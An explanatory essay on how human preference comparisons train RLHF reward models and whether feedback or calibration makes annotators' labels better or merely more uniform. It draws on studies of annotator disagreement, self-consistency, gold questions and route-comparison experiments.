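A preference between two AI responses can be right or wrong only by some standard, such as a written guideline or the wishes of the people who will use the system. The meal labelers and web searchers in earlier experiments answered questions that had an answer key, but many pairs of chatbot responses have none. Feedback can still help an annotator who overlooked something or misunderstood the instructions, but if the annotator values different things, feedback can only replace their judgment with someone else's.

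### How comparisons train a model

An annotator reads a user's request and two responses to it, then says which is better. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each pair. They chose from six options, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses as invalid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two. They could check facts online but not use language models.

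Developers use such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a score, r. The usual formula is known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the chance that an annotator picks A is 50 percent. If A's score is 2.2 higher, the chance is 90 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, where "feedback" means people's judgments of the model, not information that annotators get about their own work.

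If 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, a reward model should score A only about 0.4 points higher. But developers often reduce the labels for each pair to the majority choice before training, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that reward models trained this way strongly favored one response even when annotators had split. On one dataset, the average score gap was 1.22 points for split pairs and 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

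Developers also have a practical reason to want consistent labels. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format.

### Slips, different readings and different values

In one pair from Zhang and colleagues' data, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response uses 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other uses 53 words to say that it depends on the person. Two annotators could disagree about this pair because one skimmed the long response and missed most of its advice. That would be a mistake, which the annotator would probably correct after a second look.

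Annotators could also have understood the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Feedback can correct this by telling annotators which meaning the requester intended, though a clearer instruction could do the same for everyone at once.

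Finally, both annotators could have read everything carefully and understood the question in the same way, but one likes thorough answers and the other likes short ones. An annotator who is corrected learns what the requester wants and may comply without changing their mind, in which case their labels will reflect the requester's taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly distinguishes annotation errors, which training and clearer guidelines can reduce, from genuine variation, which requesters cannot and should not eliminate.

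Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators had diverging preferences on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The table shows how often the researchers found some of the main causes in a sample of these pairs. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
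|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. The table supports this, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and they could have mistaken a careless click for a firm preference about length when one response was long and the other short. Conversely, some disagreements about errors may have come from annotators who noticed the error but considered it minor.

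Many of these causes could be either differences in values or differences in reading, depending on the instructions. If the instructions don't mention length, a preference for short answers is a matter of taste. If they ask for the shortest complete answer, an annotator who picks the longer of two complete answers has made a mistake.

Sometimes more than one response is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They had 20 Malaysian participants judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. Participants could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

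That figure is weaker evidence of shared alternative views than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The result mainly shows that people accept most responses when they do not have to choose. It is still a good reason not to tell an annotator the losing response was wrong.

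### Following a rule or giving one's own view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that requesters should decide in advance which kind of label they want. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the requester's written rule even if they disagree with it. A social media company, for example, needs such labels to train a system that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey, and the requester learns how opinions vary.

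They illustrated the difference with an experiment on Mechanical Turk. Sixty annotators in the United Kingdom labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers had chosen posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement would be hard to reach. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups:

- The own-view group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
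- The detailed-rules group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using full guidelines, and tried to disregard personal feelings.
- The short-definition group answered the same question as the detailed-rules group, but got only a brief definition of hate speech.

| | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.72% | 0.78 |
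| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Members of the own-view group agreed on nearly three-quarters of the labels, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is low because one label was much more common than the other. The two figures imply that people labeling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67 percent of the time.

Detailed rules raised agreement by about 20 points, even though annotators received no feedback on their work. Part of the gain may have come from asking this group, and no other, to disregard personal feelings. A short definition did not measurably raise agreement, presumably because annotators filled the gaps with their own opinions. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and annotators can agree on a wrong reading of the guidelines, so it does not show how often the detailed-rules group applied them correctly.

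What feedback can do depends on which of the two kinds of labeling the requester uses. When annotators apply a rule, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the requester can correct either. When annotators give their own view, a disagreement may reflect a mistake or a real difference of opinion, and the labels alone do not show which. The requester can still point out something an annotator missed, such as an invented quotation in one response, but should then let the annotator decide whether it matters.

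Preference datasets often mix judgments that can be checked with judgments of taste. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose the better response overall, but also to penalize responses in the wrong language and check whether code followed established styles. Correcting an annotator about a response's language would be uncontroversial, but correcting one about which of two Korean poems is better would be much harder to defend.

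### When annotators agree more but represent users less

In an invented example, response A is a short, confident answer and response B is a longer one with cautions. Sixty percent of users prefer A, but the developer's guideline requires cautions, so B is correct under the guideline. At first the annotators have the same preferences as the users, so 40 percent choose B. After training with corrections, 90 percent choose B.

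Two randomly chosen annotators agree if both choose A or both choose B. The chance of this rises from

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

to

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

An annotator matches a random user if both choose A or both choose B. That chance also starts at 0.52, but after training it falls to

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who follow the guideline | 40% | 90% |
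| Chance that two annotators agree | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Chance that an annotator matches a random user | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Lead in reward score that fits the labels | 0.4 for A | 2.2 for B |

This training has raised accuracy by 50 points if the developer measures success by the guideline, but it has made the labels worse if the aim was to learn what users like, and the higher agreement would hide this. Even an annotator who knew users' tastes perfectly would not match them at a high rate, because always choosing A would match only 60 percent of users.

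The lower match with users is not always a fault, since users may prefer A only because they do not know it omits a dangerous side effect. The developer could tell a sample of users about the omission and ask them again. If most of them switch to B, the guideline was closer to what they wanted than their first answers were. If 60 percent still prefer A, the guideline conflicts with users' views of what matters, and training annotators further will not settle which is right.

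### How often people agree with each other and with themselves

Published agreement figures vary widely, partly because researchers calculate them at different stages. Weighted Cohen's kappa measures agreement, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Using all individual annotations, Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The figure for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890.

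Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. They kept the three annotations of each pair that agreed best with one another and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. Suppose five annotators rate a pair −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor response 1. The filter would keep 1, 2 and 2, which all favor response 2, although two of the five annotators preferred response 1. This filtering may produce clean training data, but the resulting kappa does not measure how often people agree about AI responses.

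For *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students independently labeled 300 pairs of responses in Chinese, with ties allowed. The three pairings of students agreed on 76.67, 78.67 and 80.00 percent of the items, above the 60 to 75 percent that the paper describes as common in earlier work. The students were all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, so a more varied group might well have agreed less.

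People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same side after three days | Share |
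|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Differences in values explain why strangers disagree, but they cannot explain these changes, because the same person judged answers to their own question both times. Not all of the changes were reversals, since participants could also move to "about the same". The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval for the overall figure runs from about 57 to 79 percent, and it would be wider if it allowed for differences between the ten people. The difference between "slightly" and "much" could be due to chance. The researchers selected pairs with large differences between the responses, and people might be less consistent on more similar pairs.

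A 68 percent match rate could mean that people misreport their preference in one choice out of five. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time, independently and with no ties. Their two answers then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. If annotators are corrected and then judge the same items again, about a third of their choices should change even if the corrections have no effect.

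People may not have a fixed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

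Feedback could make annotators who have no preference more consistent, but they would be adopting a standard rather than reporting a preference of their own. Annotators with no opinion are also hard to distinguish from inattentive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation, although someone can pass such a check and still read a greeting carelessly.

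Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. They might have held milder views, but answering at random would also lower the ratings of very harmful prompts, because random answers average about 50.

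Repeat tests cannot detect when annotators interpret the instructions differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else. To find these differences, the requester has to ask annotators how they understood the criteria or compare their answers on items where different interpretations lead to different choices.

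### Which comparisons can serve as gold questions

A gold question needs an answer that the requester can defend. When annotators follow a rule, that answer can come from the rule even if most users would choose differently, so the pair with the missing cautions could be a gold question. That pair is unsuitable when annotators give their own view, because someone could honestly choose A. In that case, the requester can use only pairs on which almost any attentive person would make the same choice, such as two answers that are identical except for an obvious arithmetic error in one.

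Liu, Cai and colleagues, who modeled bonuses for gold questions, also proposed a way to find suitable pairs automatically. A reward model estimates the probability p that people prefer one response, and software calculates its certainty as 2 × |p − 1/2|. A probability of 0.95 gives a certainty of 0.9, and a probability of 0.55 gives 0.1. The requester takes the most certain pairs and can have experts check them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded preference for over 90 percent of the most certain tenth of pairs. Some of those preferences were not human choices. In one dataset GPT-4 had rated the responses, and in another the researchers counted the safe response as the preferred one.

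The pairs with the most certain answers are unlikely to represent the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues give examples of pairs with no clearly correct answer, including two similar histories of the bed. Both start with simple platforms and end with modern mattresses, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. An annotator who always spots a dangerous answer may be no better than others at choosing between these two.

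Their experiment on Prolific, described earlier, did not test this. Annotators who passed the gold questions did better on the other items, but the researchers had filtered those items too, keeping only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The result therefore shows that gold questions can identify careless annotators on easy comparisons, but provides no evidence about close ones.

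In another invented example, 30 percent of a project's pairs have sure answers. An annotator gets 95 percent of these right and matches users on 50 percent of the rest, so the overall match is 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 50 = 63.5 percent. Raising the score on sure pairs to 100 percent would increase the overall match by only 1.5 points. The requester would then see a perfect score on the gold questions and could easily overestimate the quality of the other labels.

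Correcting annotators on sure pairs could even make their other labels worse. If the safe answer in most gold questions is a refusal, annotators may start to prefer refusals even when the request is harmless, much as CrowdFlower's search workers learned to expect the most common label. Reward models can add other biases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, extra headings and greater length were the strongest predictors of people's choices. A reward model that learned this pattern may be most certain about pairs where one response is much longer, and gold questions chosen from those pairs would teach annotators to favor length.

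## Whether feedback improves preference labels

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given a random half of annotators feedback on which of two AI responses is better and then tested all of them without feedback. In the closest work found, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a rule for comparing short routes in a simple computer game. The participants' choices then followed the rule more closely, but the program that learned from those choices did not always do better. The training combined corrections with instruction and a new question, so the effect of the corrections alone is unknown.

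### Two rules for comparing routes

In the game, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts one point on ordinary road and two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of routes, most of them three moves long. A learning program estimated the point values from their choices alone.

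The program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they compare the points collected along each route, called the partial return:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points of A − points of B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with points in place of reward scores. The other rule compares how far each route falls short of the best possible play. In a game without chance, this shortfall, called regret, is

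regret = best possible total from the start − (points collected + best possible points from the end of the route)

and

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A))).

Suppose the destination is six moves away on ordinary road. The best possible total is 45, from five moves at −1 each plus 50 for arriving. Route A goes three moves toward the destination. Route B goes three moves away and picks up a coin on the last move.

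| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected | −3 | −2 |
| Best possible points from there | 48 | 42 |
| Best possible final total | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

Someone who compares points collected would prefer B with a probability of 73 percent, while someone who compares regret would prefer A with a probability of over 99 percent. A program based on the wrong rule will therefore misinterpret the choice.

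### Showing, training and rewording

The researchers tested three ways of getting people to follow one of the rules, each against a randomly assigned control group. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched a strict version of the rule, which always favors the better route. The last column shows whether the program's learned reward function, its estimate of the point values, was usually better than the one it learned from the control group's choices.

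| Method | Rule | People (method / control) | Match, control | Match, method | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Points collected | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Points collected | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Points collected | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
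| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Points collected | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

In the first experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk saw each route's points or regret, with no instruction to use them. Their choices moved toward the displayed quantity by 20 to 27 percentage points. A real developer could not show these numbers, because calculating them requires the point values that the program is supposed to learn. The groups also judged different mixes of routes, which may explain some of the difference. Pairs in which one route ended early made up over 40 percent of the pairs in the two groups that saw numbers, compared with 21 percent in the control group.

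The second experiment, on Prolific, trained people as follows:

1. They learned to calculate points collected or the best possible final total, with feedback on their answers. Both routes in a pair started from the same place, so the route with the higher best possible total also had the lower regret.
2. They compared six pairs without guidance.
3. They learned the rule and went through a detailed example.
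4. They compared six more pairs. After each one, they saw whether they were right and why.
5. They learned which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a route because it looked promising for later when the rule counted only points so far. They then compared another six pairs with corrections.

Everyone then compared 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. Training raised the share of choices that matched the rule by about 22 percentage points when the rule was based on points collected and 7 when it was based on regret. The first gain is convincing, but the second is uncertain because the statistical tests treat each choice as independent, even though each group's choices came from only ten people. If individual match rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95 percent interval for the gain on regret would run from about −3 to 16 percentage points.

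The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred a route that ended at a sheep to one that did not. They replaced nine of 19 people in the control group, nine of 19 in the points group and one of 11 in the regret group. The control group was therefore selected more strictly than the regret group, which probably made the gain on regret look smaller.

In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game compared routes in a space game with different point values. Training on the simpler rule carried over, with a gain of 26 points, but training on regret did not. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused (2.4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, compared with 1.2) and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the cause. The control group already matched the regret rule 73 percent of the time, which left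 less room for improvement.

The third experiment changed only the question, which for the control group was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" increased how often choices matched points collected by 10 percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how often choices matched regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved choices toward its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved choices toward the other rule.

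### Why labels that fit the rule better could teach less

The researchers tested a learned reward function by having a simulated vehicle drive to maximize it, then scoring the driving with the true point values. They scaled the scores so that random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. They repeated the test for many subsets of each group's choices.

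Training people to compare the points each route collected made their choices fit the rule much better, but the program trained on those choices drove worse. This is probably because such comparisons can miss an error that affects every move equally. If the program overestimates the value of each move by two points, two three-move routes both gain six points, and the comparison between them stays the same. But each ordinary move now appears to earn a point instead of costing one, so the vehicle would score highest by driving around forever. Only pairs in which one route ends early can expose this error. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the program learned near-optimal driving more often.

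The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned reward, which contradicts this result. Its evidence for the improvements is also fairly weak. There were no significance tests for driving, and the subsets in each group came from the same ten people. In the space game, the driving improved after regret training even though the choices fit the rule no better than the control group's, so something other than the training may have caused the improvement.

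### How much of this was feedback

The trained groups received an explanation of the rule, a worked example, practice and corrections. They then answered a question that named the quantity to compare, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered the neutral question. Some of the gain must come from asking people directly for what the researchers wanted. In the third experiment, rewording the question alone produced a gain of 10 points, about half the gain from training on the same rule, even though the new wording was less explicit than the trained groups' question.

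To isolate the effect of feedback, the researchers would have needed to give two groups the same explanation, example, practice pairs and final question, but show corrections to only one group. The rule for points collected is so simple that corrections may have added little. Even for regret, people who followed the rule more closely in the last six practice pairs did not follow it more closely afterward (correlation −0.14), although ten people are too few to rule out a relationship.

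The task also differs from judging chatbots in ways that favor training. Everyone knew the point values, so the training could change how people turned their goals into choices without changing the goals themselves. Nobody can give an annotator the true values of warmth, brevity and accuracy in a chat response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most training of language models involves single responses, for which the two rules largely coincide. Their results may matter more for comparisons of long conversations or of AI agents that take many steps.

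### Suggestions that move labels

Outside information can change annotators' labels even when nobody knows which labels are right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment with labels suggested by a language model, annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and marked themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

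Without suggestions, these majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40 percent on average. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. All five annotators accepted 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38 percent when the software had already highlighted them. Annotators without suggestions found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while those with suggestions found 19.

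The study had no independent answer key, so it cannot show whether the labels became more or less accurate. The suggestions may have helped annotators notice themes they would otherwise have missed, or annotators may have accepted whatever looked plausible. They failed simple comprehension questions about equally often with and without suggestions, so they had not stopped reading altogether. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) similarly reports that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and therefore with each other. Model-written feedback on chat responses could have the same effect.

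### The nearest tests with AI-written text

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tests feedback more directly, using a task that resembles a preference comparison but has a definite answer. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages; each pair had one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after each pair or to see only their overall results at the end.

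People with feedback were right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent without it. Their odds of a right answer rose by about 5 percent with each pair of passages, while the other group did not improve. People tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was written by a human. Feedback seems to have weakened this misleading habit, which was much stronger in the group without it. That group was also least accurate when it felt most confident.

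This is good evidence that short corrections without explanations can change how people compare two texts. But participants received feedback through the last pair, so the experiment did not measure how accurate they would be without it. Participants also said which passage read more easily. That question is much closer to what a chatbot developer asks, but the researchers could not mark the answers right or wrong.

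Other studies of AI responses, including the year-long IBM study, did not randomly assign annotators to receive feedback. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded AI responses before and after a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and the researchers compared both rounds with expert labels. The description mentions no control group. Both rounds seem to have used the same responses, so annotators could have improved by remembering what they had decided in the workshop.

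### Which parts of a preference could improve

An overall preference combines several judgments, and feedback should help with some more than others.

| Part of the judgment | Can it have an answer key? | What feedback could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes, if someone can check the claims | Which claims to check, and how |
| Code and mathematics | Often, by running the code or checking the steps | To test an answer instead of trusting its presentation |
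| Following the user's instructions | Usually, for explicit requirements such as length | How strictly to apply a requirement |
| Tone and taste | Only if the requester sets a style rule | What the requester likes |

Annotators could get better at judging factual accuracy. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), they may give too much weight to good writing when a response contains many factual claims. Corrections could help them notice this, much as feedback made the Czech readers rely less on readability. One corrected fact will seldom help with the next response, just as the solution to one search puzzle did not solve the next, but the habit of checking claims could carry over.

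Showing raters evidence may help more reliably than giving them a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people on Prolific check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least certain, unaided raters were right 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. The p-value was 0.023, but the study tested nine kinds of help, so luck may have contributed to this result.

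Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Raters who saw these did better when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and not significantly worse when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 percent in the first round of the same research to 82.7 percent in a later round. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but they did not randomly assign people to have more practice, weaker raters may have left, and some people may have seen the same sentences before. The raters' answers to quiz questions were corrected in a short tutorial, but the study does not describe corrections on the sentences they rated, so the increase is not evidence that feedback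 improves accuracy.

Judging whether a response follows instructions resembles the tasks in which corrections have worked best. If a user asks for 100 words and a response has 104, the annotator needs to know whether the requester counts this as a failure. The annotator can learn this from one correction and apply it to every later response with a word limit, though a sentence in the instructions would work too.

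Questions about tone have no correct answer unless the requester sets one, for example by deciding that its chatbot should avoid jokes. Corrections can probably teach annotators that rule, but their labels will then not show whether users like jokes.

Even an annotator who judges facts and instruction-following perfectly still has to choose which response is better overall. Suppose one response has a minor error but explains the subject clearly, while the other is correct but hard to follow. Feedback can teach the annotator to notice the error, but someone still has to decide how much it matters. A requester could therefore ask separately which response has fewer errors, which follows the instructions better, and which the annotator prefers, and give corrections only on the first two.

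### For and against a shared standard

Many projects already calibrate annotators before they start, training them to apply a common standard. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared AI-written reports. Each first judged 20 practice pairs that the researchers had labeled after long discussion. Annotators had to match at least 80 percent of those labels and then pass a discussion with the lead annotator. The raters for *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) discussed a set of examples together and agreed on how to apply the criteria. The paper says this made their ratings more consistent but describes no comparison with uncalibrated raters.

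Like screening with gold questions, this kind of entry test selects people who already share the researchers' views, so higher agreement among those admitted would not show that anyone had learned.

The main argument for calibration is that annotators will use some standard anyway. Without guidance, each one decides privately whether a small error outweighs a friendly tone, and the developer cannot see or question that decision as they could a written standard. Even a neutral-looking question does not reveal pure preferences, since changing a few words shifted people's choices in the delivery game. Calibration can also suit the labels to the program that will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this may be worthwhile even if scientists could describe people's natural choices perfectly, because learning from choices that follow another rule might require less data or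 simpler calculations.

The researchers' own results also show the danger of training people to follow a rule when they label. Without training, people's choices matched regret 69 percent of the time and points collected only 54 percent, so training on points collected moved people away from the rule that described their choices better. When asked how often they agreed with what they had been taught, people trained on points collected averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. Many had evidently applied a rule they only partly accepted, and a developer could not have known this from their labels alone.

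A shared standard can also lead annotators to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot correct, and it can erase useful differences in their judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* notes that some research depends on varied perspectives, for example on what counts as hate speech.

Calibration is therefore easiest to justify for errors and explicit requirements, where an annotator who sees the evidence would usually accept the correction. It is hardest to justify for taste, unless the developer openly wants a house style. Safety rules fall in between. A developer may have good reasons to enforce a policy that many users dislike, but should not then describe the labels as users' preferences.

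One experiment could test both uses of feedback. Researchers would give all annotators the same instructions and practice pairs, show corrections to a random half, and have everyone judge new pairs a week later. They could score judgments about facts and instruction-following against an answer key, and compare overall choices with those of a separate sample of users. To detect carelessness, the new pairs should include what Ghafouri and colleagues call clear cases, such as a response that is obviously off-topic. If annotators also repeated some earlier comparisons, the control group would show how many choices change without corrections. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a third changed after three days. If feedback improved the factual scores but moved overall choices away from those of users, it would have taught annotators to find errors but also replaced their preferences.
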